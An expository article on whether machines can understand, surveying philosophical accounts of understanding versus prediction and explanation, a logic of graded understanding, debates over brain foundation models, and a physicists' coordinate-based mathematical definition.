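# Whether a machine can understand what it processes: mathematical definitions of understanding

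## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine understands

Machine understanding is a computer system's real or apparent grasp of a subject, such as a language, a disease or the motion of a falling stone. The question of whether machines can understand is as old as computing. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, trace it to Ada Lovelace, whose remarks of 1843 suggest she would have said no. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, have made the question pressing because they now answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that the word "understanding" has no agreed, rigorous definition. Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it understands. Several researchers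 have tried to resolve this by defining the word exactly, some of them mathematically.

An invented example from *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a definition has to settle. Two programs each take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP computes nothing and finds its answer in a stored table of past observations of how far an object fell in one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air friction, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times that are in the table. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

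Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who are asked which understands falling objects better, LOOK-UP, which uses a table, or EQUATION, which uses a formula. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because she thinks a good score is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because he thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and that the formula captures something about how the distances come about that is at best implicit in the table. The two scientists agree on the facts, and another test of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

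### System and target

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system, which does the understanding, and a target, which is what it understands. A claim that leaves either one vague is hard to check. In the question "Do language models understand language?", "language models" could mean the whole class of such programs, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model and the person prompting it, taken as a unit. "Language" could mean English syntax or the meanings of words.

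The choice of system matters in real cases. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs give people no insight. Their objection concerns human mathematicians. The proof's correctness does not settle the separate question of whether Claude understands it, or whether Claude and Alpöge understand it as a pair.

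The target needs the same care, and some of the disagreement over LOOK-UP and EQUATION may be about the target. The table is hard to improve on if the target is "how far things fall through air in the times on the list", but it is of little use if the target is gravity. With the Moon's 1.6 in place of 9.8, the formula gives lunar distances, whereas the table would need new measurements.

A vague target can also make a failure look bigger than it is. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 experiment in which Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that a character who reads the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to account for the character being able to see the popcorn. He took such failures as a sign that the model had no understanding of other minds.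 Later researchers found that many of the errors went away once the story spelled out what a transparent bag implies, so at least those errors came from a gap in what the model had learned about bags.

### What understanding might consist in

Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, in which understanding consists of what a system can do. The account has respected precedents, including Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if an observer cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. It also fits the way AI developers compare models, by their scores on standard sets of test questions called benchmarks.

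A defender of this account need not side with LOOK-UP. When both programs are given 2.5 seconds, a time that is not in the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the ability that counts is generalisation, meaning success on cases that were not in the data a system started from, then EQUATION does better on an ability-based account too. Dr Benchmark's mistake, if she makes one, is to count the wrong performance. Her harder problem is deciding how much to infer from the answers she has seen. From EQUATION's success in a vacuum she might credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum, and she cannot decide between these from the score alone.

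Dr Decode holds a model-based account, in which understanding consists of what a system has inside it. EQUATION contains an explicit representation of how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP does not, even if the two programs have given identical answers to every question so far. The account's weakness is that someone has to specify which internal properties count and then find them. Having those properties is also not enough. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, and few people would say that this person understands the law. Some philosophers therefore combine the accounts and require both the right internal properties and the abilities that result from them.

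On an ability-based account, a test score may be part of what understanding consists in, while on a model-based account it can only be evidence of understanding. In practice, people tend to treat scores as evidence, even when they rely on benchmarks, because their claims nearly always go beyond the questions in the test. For example, a high mark on the American bar exam is a sign of legal understanding in a graduate, since people who earn such marks usually have the knowledge and experience that go with them. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top 10%. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual inference from mark to understanding rests on assumptions about people that nobody had shown to hold for the machine.

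Some philosophers also consider history. They require the internal model or the ability to have come about through the right kind of contact with the target. On this view, an image classifier's "class 949" is a class of strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Or suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, but conversations with another woman, Alex B., would have left the program in exactly the same state. Anyone inclined to say that it understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, because nothing inside the program and nothing it can do distinguishes the two. For the falling objects, it is unclear whether the requirement is met. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has an excellent link to the world, but only to a narrow part of it.

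Others hold that understanding requires experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a girl of 13 hears from her mother that she doesn't yet know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows the word. The man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers Chinese messages from a rule book without knowing the language, also seems to lack something that a Chinese speaker feels. But there is no accepted way to measure experience, and requiring it does not help distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a way to reach understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps a person must have loved to build an internal model of love, and the understanding lies in the model.

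On any of these views, understanding can come in degrees. An internal model that contains Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. An ability can be broader or narrower, and contact with strawberries can be more or less direct. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, places a system that only memorises its data at zero and expects most real systems to fall in the middle. Keller and Eisenmann complain that critics often treat failure at one kind of task as proof that a capacity is absent altogether, but this follows only if the capacity is all or nothing.

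### The vocabulary of probability and machine learning

The exact definitions use a few technical terms. A bit is a quantity with two possible values, 0 and 1. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit, and a picture made of a million dots, each black or white, takes a million bits.

Three bits can form eight strings, from 000 to 111. Suppose each string has probability 1/8. An event is a set of these strings. For example, the event "the string begins with 1" contains four strings, so its probability is 1/2. The eight strings, the events and the probability of each event together form a probability space.

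A random variable assigns a number to each outcome. The first bit of the string is a random variable, and so is the number of 1s in the string. The number of 1s takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and these probabilities make up its distribution. Its expected value is the sum of each value times its probability, which here is 1.5.

Random variables are independent when knowing the values of some gives no information about the others. The probability of any combination of values is then the product of the separate probabilities. When all eight strings are equally likely, the three bits are independent. Each bit is 1 with probability ½, so the probability of 111, for example, is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

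Bits that are independent across all strings can become dependent within a subset. *Understanding understanding* (Jakovac, Berényi and Posfay, 2020) uses the subset C = {001, 010, 100, 111}. The distribution conditional on C excludes every other string and gives each member probability 1/4. Each bit is still 1 half of the time, and any two bits are still independent. For instance, the first two are both 1 only in 111, which has probability 1/4, or ½ × ½. But the three bits together are not independent, because every string in C has an odd number of 1s, so any two bits determine the third. The string 111 has probability 1/4, whereas the product of the separate probabilities is 1/8. Someone who knew only how often each bit is 1, and drew the three bits separately, would get a string outside C half of the time. The same is true on a much larger scale of photographs of cats, whose pixels depend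 on one another in ways that no single pixel shows.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A network with a single unit might compute max(0, wx + b). With w = 2 and b = −1, an input of 3 gives 5 and an input of 0 gives 0. Larger networks arrange many such units in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. One of Freeborn's examples is a network that takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, as a list of 784 numbers, and returns the probability that it shows a cat. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. Engineers then try the network on test data, kept out of training, to see whether it generalises or has only memorised the training data.

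A good fit to the training data cannot settle that. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned purely random labels without error, which is possible only by memorising them. Networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real. So you cannot tell from a network's design whether it will end up resembling LOOK-UP or EQUATION.

A large language model is a neural network that processes text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts the list based on the earlier text, so the list for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before. It then returns a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to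 the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce sentences. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, and write out intermediate steps before answering.

Some critics argue that nothing trained only to predict the next token could understand anything. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are just as simple, yet they have led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This removes one reason to deny that a machine understands, but it doesn't show that any machine does. Showing that requires looking at what a particular model can do or has inside it.

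### Why a precise definition, and what it should do

Some people would rather drop the word "understanding" when discussing machines. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call them deflationists if they think language models should be described only in mathematical or statistical terms, and indifferentists if they think it does not matter whether a model understands as long as its output is good. They answer both with the example of a doctor who has asked an AI model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark does not settle this, because a model can reach that score through shortcuts and superficial cues. The model's record on similar cases would help, but she cannot tell which cases are similar without knowing the disease, which is what she is trying to find out. She needs to know whether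 the model tracks how causes and symptoms are connected. Queloz and Beckmann argue that asking this brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

A deflationist could accept all of this and keep using the other name. This is still a good argument for having a definition, because the doctor needs the distinction whatever she calls it.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham want a definition because the debate goes nowhere without one. One side asserts that understanding needs an internal model of the world, and the other can only answer, "I assert not; can we go have lunch now?" Jakovac and colleagues, who approach the question as physicists, note that a network trained from different starting weights, or shown its examples in a different order, ends up with different weights and about the same accuracy. No single weight seems to mean anything on its own, so an account of what the network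 understands has to look at what the weights describe together.

A useful definition of understanding should at least exclude mere recall; otherwise a large enough look-up table would qualify. It should also allow degrees and be testable, so that people who disagree about whether a machine understands could in principle settle the question by experiment. Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, tried to meet these demands for algorithms, with a five-level scale. Take Euclid's method of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. At the first level, a system gives the answer for 24 and 15. At the second it writes out the steps, and at the third it writes a program that handles any pair. Reid and Vempala concede that a fixed script could do all three. At the fourth level, the system gives an explanation suited to a particular student, or an example with a given property,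 such as the number below 55 that makes the method take the most steps when paired with 55, which is 34. At the fifth, it answers questions about what would change if the method or its inputs were different.

Even at the upper levels, it is difficult for a definition of understanding to be testable and also exclude recall. A test is a finite list of questions, and somebody could write a table of the right answers to any such list, explanations included, so a score alone never rules out recall. An examiner can reach high confidence, though not certainty, by drawing questions at random from a range too large for anyone to have listed, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham do. She can also inspect the system's internals for something like the formula in EQUATION, but Chen and colleagues warn that the tools for doing this to a neural network work only under limited conditions and that some are unreliable.

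## How understanding differs from predicting, knowing and explaining

Most tests of a machine check whether its answers are right, and when the questions are about nature, a right answer is often a correct prediction. Long before machine learning, philosophers of science argued that someone can predict well while understanding little. They disagree about what such a person lacks, and a machine would have to meet a different requirement under each of their views.

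### Prediction without understanding

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin compared two groups of ancient astronomers. The Babylonians kept records of the sky for centuries and found arithmetical patterns in them. They knew that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, about 18 years, so they could predict when one was possible. They seem to have had no theory of what the Moon is or why it goes dark. The Ionians, Greek thinkers on the coast of what is now Turkey, had theories but made almost no forecasts. In the sixth century BC, Anaximander proposed that the Sun and Moon are holes in huge hollow rings filled with fire, and that an eclipse happens when a hole gets blocked.

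Toulmin thought that the Ionians were looking for something the Babylonians did not have, an account that makes sense of eclipses, even though Anaximander's account was wrong and his rings could not be used to date the next eclipse. Without such an account, the Babylonians also tried to forecast earthquakes and plagues of locusts from their records, and they could not work out from their arithmetic why it succeeded for the Moon and not for locusts. Toulmin also pointed out that a theory can explain without predicting. The theory of evolution explains how species arise, but biologists do not use it to predict which species will appear next.

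A barometer is a simpler example of the same point. When its needle falls, a storm often follows, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A forecaster who knows only that the two go together will predict storms well for years. But if she carries the barometer up a 100-metre hill, the needle will fall about as far as it does before bad weather, and she will wrongly predict a storm.

The flagpole is a harder case, because it involves a law of nature and a valid calculation. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws and the conditions at the time. Suppose a flagpole is 14 metres high and the Sun stands 35° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length is the height divided by tan 35°, which is 0.70, and the shadow is 20 metres long. This explains the shadow's length. But the calculation also works in reverse, since 20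 × 0.70 = 14, so by Hempel's standard the shadow would explain why the pole is 14 metres high. It doesn't. The pole has that height because somebody built it that way. A neural network trained to work out heights from shadows could be perfectly accurate without containing anything that corresponds to the fact that shadows depend on poles.

### Grasping how things connect

One proposal is that the Babylonians had the facts but not the connections between them. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of knowing that it is raining just by opening your eyes, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. For Jonathan Kvanvig, to understand a subject is to "grasp explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information" in it. His best-known example is a reader with a history book about the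 Comanche that is full of errors, every one of which the reader's dyslexia happens to turn into a truth. Kvanvig accepts that this reader understands the subject, because the information is true and fits together in the reader's mind, however it got there.

Many philosophers find this too generous. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, denies that understanding can come from sheer luck. Duncan Pritchard takes a position in between. Suppose your house has burned down, and only one person you could ask knows that faulty wiring caused it. Everyone else would tell you a plausible but false story. If you happen to ask the person who knows, Pritchard thinks you can understand why the house burned down, even though you were too lucky to count as knowing it. The disagreement matters for a language model trained on unreliable text. If the errors happened to cancel out, leaving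 the model with a true and well-connected picture of the Comanche, it would meet Kvanvig's conditions on truth and connection but not Grimm's condition on how the picture came about.

For Kvanvig, the connections hold between pieces of information. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, instead argues that we primarily understand the causal relationships in the world, or more broadly the relationships that determine what is possible. A visitor who uses a map of Manhattan to learn how the streets are laid out understands the streets rather than the map.

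Grimm has since added that the map in the mind must be "mobile". In a causal map, each point is a quantity that can take different values, and arrows show which quantities depend on which. A map for the barometer would have one arrow from air pressure to the needle and another from air pressure to the storm. Someone who has grasped this map can see that changing the pressure will alter both the needle and the storm, and that pushing the needle down by hand will alter nothing else. To understand in this sense, a machine would need a representation in which it can change one value and update those that depend on it, not just the stored sentence "low pressure causes storms".

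### Answering what-if questions

James Woodward makes the idea of grasping easier to test. On his account, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, "seeing" how things are connected means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" This resolves the flagpole puzzle, because the what-if questions have different answers in each direction even though the arithmetic is the same. If the pole had been 7 metres high, the shadow would have been 10 metres long. If someone had shortened the shadow by waiting until the Sun was higher, the pole would still have been 14 metres high.

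Woodward's questions concern interventions, changes that someone makes to one quantity while leaving its other causes alone. This makes his account hard to satisfy for a machine that has learned from records. The machine can learn from thousands of past readings how often storms follow a falling barometer needle, but those readings alone may not show what would happen if someone moved the needle. To find out, it would have to know more about how the data arose, run experiments, or draw on what people have written about their own experiments. Language models have plenty of such writing. An examiner can test whether they can extend it to interventions that nobody has described, and the top level of Reid and Vempala's scale for algorithms requires much the same ability.

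The account does not say how many such questions a system must be able to answer, or which ones matter most.

### Having a correct explanation

Other philosophers think that explanation comes first and that the ability to answer such questions follows from it. Michael Strevens's slogan is "No understanding without explanation". He holds that to understand why something happened is to grasp a correct explanation of it, one that picks out the causal factors that made a difference. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is knowing a correct explanation. He grants that this takes abilities, but calls them "especially unspecial" because scientists use the same ones to test hypotheses and discard the bad ones. If he is right, theories of knowledge and of explanation already account fully for understanding.

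Bradford Skow objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that someone can know that a piece of litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red. She would also have to know how acid changes the colour. Grimm replies that this sets the bar too high. Someone who knows she is chopping onions understands why her eyes are watering, even if she has no idea how onions cause this. Others allow that the person with the litmus paper understands a little. Khalifa can accept this too, because he places understanding on a scale that runs from minimal through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal that nobody reaches.

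This account is hard to apply to machines because philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, and Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether present AI systems believe anything. They suggest replacing belief with some other internal representation that has the same explanatory content. A machine would then understand why litmus paper turns red if it represents the chemistry correctly, which makes the revised account model-based.

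### Being able to explain for oneself

In an example from Alison Hills, someone tells me that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to people in great need. I may believe this and still barely understand how the reason supports the conclusion. Hills says that I then lack "cognitive control" over the two claims. If I had it, I could follow another person's explanation, give one in my own words, and draw the conclusion from the reason myself. I could also reason the same way about similar cases, for instance by judging whether the same reason applies to a charity that wastes most of what it receives.

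If understanding is an ability, that would explain why it is hard to pass on just by telling someone. I can tell you that the next train leaves at 4:15, and then you know it too. But a teacher who understands type 2 diabetes can tell her students everything she knows about it, and some of them will still not understand it. Grimm thinks that this exaggerates the difference between understanding and knowledge. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once, because you already know how traffic delays people.

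A language model has acquired nearly everything it has from what people have written, but neither Hills's view nor Grimm's supports the conclusion that it can only ever have second-hand knowledge. Students also start from what others tell them, and some of them end up with the ability. Hills's test concerns what a model can do with an explanation. Current models follow and restate explanations easily, so the test is now informative only when it uses a similar but not identical case that the examiner has made up for the occasion.

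The philosopher Robert Brandom goes further and bases understanding purely on ability. He advises students of mathematics to practise the moves until they master them, rather than wait for a moment of insight. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, reply much as they did with the doctor and her AI model, that past performance is too little evidence to go by. They argue that understanding depends on how someone's mind is organised, and that people look for it because it is a good sign of competence in conditions nobody has yet observed. This also explains what was missing in Babylon, where an excellent record of predicting eclipses was no guide to success in predicting locusts.

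### Using an intelligible theory

Henk de Regt contrasts prediction with understanding less sharply than Toulmin did. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) holds that understanding phenomena means being able to use a theory to predict how they will behave. He emphasizes use, and calls a theory intelligible to scientists if it has features that help them build models with it. Intelligibility therefore depends on both the theory and the scientists who work with it, since different features help different scientists. Some physicists want a theory they can picture, while others are content with an abstract one that unifies many results.

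*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his test for intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". His favourite illustration is the theory that a gas consists of molecules in motion. Anyone who pictures a gas this way can see, without an equation, that heating it in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

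The formula-based program for falling objects fails this test because it only does exact calculations. To pass, a machine would have to predict roughly how a system will respond, and explain why, before working out any numbers. The test is easy to set, but it may not suit fast machines. People benefit from qualitative shortcuts because they calculate slowly. A program that can run a million exact simulations in a second has little use for shortcuts, and it is not clear that it understands less without them. De Regt's definition describes what makes theories usable for human scientists, so extending it to machines would mean finding out what makes theories usable for machines.

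### Whether understanding must be true

Knowledge has to be true, so nobody can know that the Sun is a hole in a ring of fire. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding must also be true, or "factive", mainly because scientists use idealisations, which are descriptions they know to be false.

The frictionless plane is the standard example. A block on a frictionless 30° slope accelerates at g sin 30°, or 4.9 metres per second squared, whatever its weight. Real slopes all have friction, and with a coefficient of 0.02, roughly that of steel on ice, the acceleration is 4.7. Yet physics students learn about real slopes from the frictionless one, and seem to understand them better for it.

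Catherine Elgin argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023) that understanding is not factive. On her account, science gives us understanding partly through models, idealisations and distortions, so understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample card, which shows a customer what a shade of yellow is like even though it may not match exactly. Angela Potochnik reaches a similar view by arguing that the systems scientists study have many tangled causes, and people can follow only a few at a time. A scientist may get those few right, but only by misrepresenting the rest.

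Factivists reply that the false part of an idealisation is never what makes it helpful. Strevens's example is the ideal gas law, which treats the long-range forces between molecules as zero. At a fixed temperature, halving the volume of a gas roughly doubles its pressure, and this result can be derived whether the forces are zero or merely tiny. By setting them to zero, the physicist conveys the truth that they make no difference here. The slope example fits this reading, since the falsehood seems to be useful exactly when it stands in for a truth. The frictionless plane helps with a block on ice, where friction hardly matters. It doesn't help us understand why a rubber block with a coefficient of friction of 0.6 stays put, because friction is what holds that block still.

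This does not settle the matter, because the answer depends largely on what one is trying to explain. Friction makes no difference to why blocks slide down icy slopes, but it fully explains why this block accelerates at 4.7 m/s² rather than 4.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Strevens and Potochnik may differ less than they appear to, because he has the general event in mind and she has the concrete one.

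The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* also covers positions in between, with separate sections on weak and moderate versions of the truth requirement. Kvanvig, for example, allows someone who understands a subject to hold a few false beliefs at its edges, as long as the central ones are true. Elgin offers Copernicus as a counterexample. A central claim of Copernicus's theory, that the Earth moves around the Sun in a circle, is false, but he still understood the heavens better than Ptolemy, who had put the Earth in the middle.

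De Regt drops the requirement altogether and makes intelligibility the crucial condition. Anaximander's rings still fail de Regt's definition, because they generated no predictions. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, disagree with de Regt at least about the highest grade of understanding. They require sufficient truth and accuracy as well as intelligibility, and they deny that novel predictions are necessary.

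A strict truth requirement would be nearly useless for machines, because whatever a neural network represents about falling objects or human diseases is bound to be approximate, as is what physicists and doctors represent. A workable definition has to specify which errors are allowed. Strevens offers a reasonable starting point, which is that a system may be wrong about whatever makes no difference to what it is supposed to understand.

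### "Understands why" as a formal operator

In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, Kᵢφ is the standard notation for "agent *i* knows that φ". It is true when φ holds in every situation the agent cannot rule out. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) extends this to understanding and to comparisons between agents.

Wei starts from an existing logic of knowing why, in which *t* : φ means that *t* is an explanation of φ. An agent knows why φ when

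∃*t* Kᵢ(*t* : φ),

that is, when there is an explanation *t* and the agent knows that it explains φ. Since ∃*t* stands outside the K, the same explanation has to work in every situation the agent cannot rule out. In an earlier paper Wei had added a second layer for understanding:

∃*t*₁ ∃*t*₂ Kᵢ(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : φ)).

Here *t*₂ explains why *t*₁ explains φ. A child who has heard that faulty wiring burned the house down has *t*₁, while an electrician also has *t*₂, because she can say how a loose connection heats up until it sets fire to nearby material. Skow's litmus paper case has the same structure.

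The new logic replaces the two layers with a series of levels. Uᵢⁿφ means that agent *i* meets the *n*th standard for understanding why φ. Level 1 is minimal understanding, which is equivalent to knowing why. Level 2 is everyday understanding, and some higher level represents a typical scientist's understanding. Ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every finite level. An explanation must have a grade of at least *n* to support a claim of understanding at level *n*.

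The grades matter when an agent is unsure which explanation is correct. Suppose a ranger knows that either lightning or arson started a forest fire, and has a grade 2 explanation for each. Neither explanation works in every situation she cannot rule out. The combined explanation "lightning or arson" does, but under Wei's rules a combination has a lower grade than the weaker of its parts, so this one has grade 1 at most. It can give the ranger minimal understanding but not everyday understanding. If both explanations had grade 1, the combination would have grade 0 and would support no understanding.

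The formula (*i* ≻ *j*)φ means that *i* understands why φ better than *j* does. The comparison is specific to φ, so an agent who understands eclipses better than another may understand locusts less well. In this logic, an agent can also know a logical truth without understanding why it holds, as when a mathematician accepts a theorem only because a computer has checked the proof. Wei proves that for any fixed finite number of levels, a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula follows from the rules of the logic.

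Wei's logic does not determine whether a given machine understands eclipses, because it takes the explanations and their grades as given. Wei deliberately leaves open what makes one standard stricter than another. A stricter standard might require explanations that are more specific, are better integrated, or hold up under more what-if questions. Strevens and Woodward could therefore both use the logic and still disagree about every case.

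### Models that predict the brain

Neuroscientists are debating whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain how the brain works. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain, which are large neural networks trained on vast amounts of recorded brain activity. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building one in 2026. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on this question and on whether explaining the brain requires modelling the body as well.

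Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) blurs the distinction between a model that understands the brain and one that helps neuroscientists understand it. The second matters more here. The subtitle describes the model as "trained to understand" how the human brain processes complex stimuli, but the reported result is that it predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound, at 70 times the resolution of similar models. Meta expects researchers to use it to test theories without human subjects. That would be a real help, as a very good barometer is to a meteorologist, but the theories would still have to come from elsewhere.

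There is a good explanation of why such models predict well. An April 2026 perspective in The Transmitter cites findings that activity in a population of neurons follows collective patterns, which researchers can recover from quite different subsets of the neurons. The patterns are the same across individuals and often similar across related tasks, so a model can learn them by pooling data from many brains. But this explanation uses neuroscience to explain the models, whereas the hope is to use the models to explain the brain.

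Brunton has argued for years that the brain can't be understood on its own. In her contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), she writes that nervous systems evolved together with the bodies they control, and that the brain senses and acts on the world only through the body. In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues also warn about simulations that join a brain to a body. They connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly. The worm's network received the fly's sensory signals, and a second, artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though roundworms have no legs. The researchers conclude that the exercise "teaches us nothing about either animal".

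The sphinx imitates behaviour, whereas TRIBE v2 predicts brain responses, so the sphinx does not show that brain foundation models are empty in the same way. It does show that a model's output can closely match the data even when its mechanism is entirely wrong, because a sufficiently flexible network in the middle will compensate for the error. On Woodward's account, the sphinx fails because it cannot be used to predict how silencing a certain neuron would change a real fly's gait, since the neuron belongs to a worm.

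Researchers have proposed several ways of getting from prediction to explanation. One is to build models that are understandable from the start. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) calls for simulations that couple brain, body and environment and whose internal structure reflects the biology, rather than black boxes that must be explained afterward. Another is to examine the inside of an existing model. *How Neural is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2025) studies a leading model of neural activity as a physiologist would study an animal, showing it controlled stimuli and recording how each artificial neuron responds over time. Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University are optimistic that foundation models can transform brain science, but the title of their paper, *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), distinguishes prediction from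 understanding. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), the revolution depends on scientists learning more about the mechanisms inside the models.

Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that nobody built AI models to explain the brain and proposes using them much as biologists use fruit flies. Researchers can easily answer what-if questions about a model because they can change its parts at will and see what happens, which they can rarely do with a human brain. The answers apply to the brain only to the extent that the model's parts correspond to the brain's, and accurate predictions of brain responses do not establish that they do.

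## Understanding as a way of describing a set of inputs

In 2020, Jakovac, Berényi and Posfay, physicists at the Wigner Research Centre in Budapest, defined understanding a set of things as having the right coordinates for it. Coordinates are numbers that together identify each thing uniquely, as pixel values identify an image. The target is therefore always a set, and the system can be a physicist or a neural network, as long as it can supply the coordinates. This definition avoids words such as "grasp", "explanation" and "intelligible", which the philosophers' accounts depend on and which are hard to turn into a test.

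### From one picture to a collection

Their opening example is Renoir's painting *Woman with a Cat*. A computer stores a photograph of it as a million pixels. A forger would think of it as a series of brush strokes. Someone in a gallery might say that it shows a woman with a tabby cat, and that she wears a yellow blouse and has her blond hair in a bun. With about a million such details, this description would be as exact as the pixels. Each description identifies the picture, and which one is best depends on whether you want to store the painting, copy it or enjoy it.

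The same painting could belong to the set of all Renoirs, all cat pictures, or all pictures whose top left pixel is brown. Pixels describe the last set well, because checking one pixel is enough to tell whether a picture belongs to it, but they describe cat pictures badly, because no single pixel has the same colour in all of them. Jakovac and colleagues conclude that what we can understand is a subset of some larger set, and that the best descriptions depend on the subset.

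*Entropy of (artificial) intelligence* (Jakovac, 2022) gives a simpler example, using points on a flat surface. For a single point, the usual coordinates x and y are as good as any. If there are many points, all on a circle of radius 5 around the origin, x and y depend on each other, since a point with x = 3 must have y = 4 or y = −4. Distance from the centre and direction are then better coordinates. The distance is always 5, so it describes what the points have in common, while the direction can be anything and distinguishes one point from another. The 2020 definition extends this separation of shared and distinguishing properties to any finite set.

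### Inputs, coordinates and probabilities

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, which must be finite. If X contains every million-pixel picture in which each pixel can have any of 2²⁴ colours (about 16.7 million), then X has about 10^7,224,720 members. Nearly all of them look like noise. The set to be understood is a subset C of X, such as the pictures of cats.

A coordinate system is a function

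ξ : X → Bᴺ

that gives each input its own string of N values from a set B, which is usually {0, 1}. The function is a bijection, meaning that no two inputs share a string and no string is left over, so anyone who has the string can recover the input. Reassigning the strings among the inputs in any way gives another coordinate system. For the eight strings of three bits, there are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 of them. Jakovac and colleagues treat a neural network as part of a coordinate system, which further outputs could complete so that it becomes reversible. For large pictures, the networks of any given design can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible systems.

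Next, every input in X gets the same probability, 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of members of X. This says nothing about how often a picture turns up in the world, where cats are far more common than screens of noise. It is a way of counting. Each coordinate ξᵢ is now a random variable, and its distribution over C is the proportion of members of C that have each value:

p⁽ᶜ⁾(ξᵢ = σ) = (number of x in C with ξᵢ(x) = σ) / |C|.

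The joint distribution of several coordinates is the same kind of count, taken over combinations of values.

Two extreme cases make the point about Renoir exact. In every coordinate system, if C contains a single picture, each coordinate has a fixed value over C, and if C is X, the set of all pictures, each bit is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, and all the bits are independent. So one description is better than another only for sets between these extremes.

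### Probability over inputs rather than outputs

A typical image classifier works with probabilities over its output labels. Given a picture, it might return 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The picture is fixed and the label is uncertain. Jakovac and colleagues reverse this. In their scheme, a picture either belongs to C or does not, and the probabilities describe how the coordinates vary from one picture to another. (A definition that Leyton-Brown and Shoham proposed in 2024 puts the probability on questions instead.)

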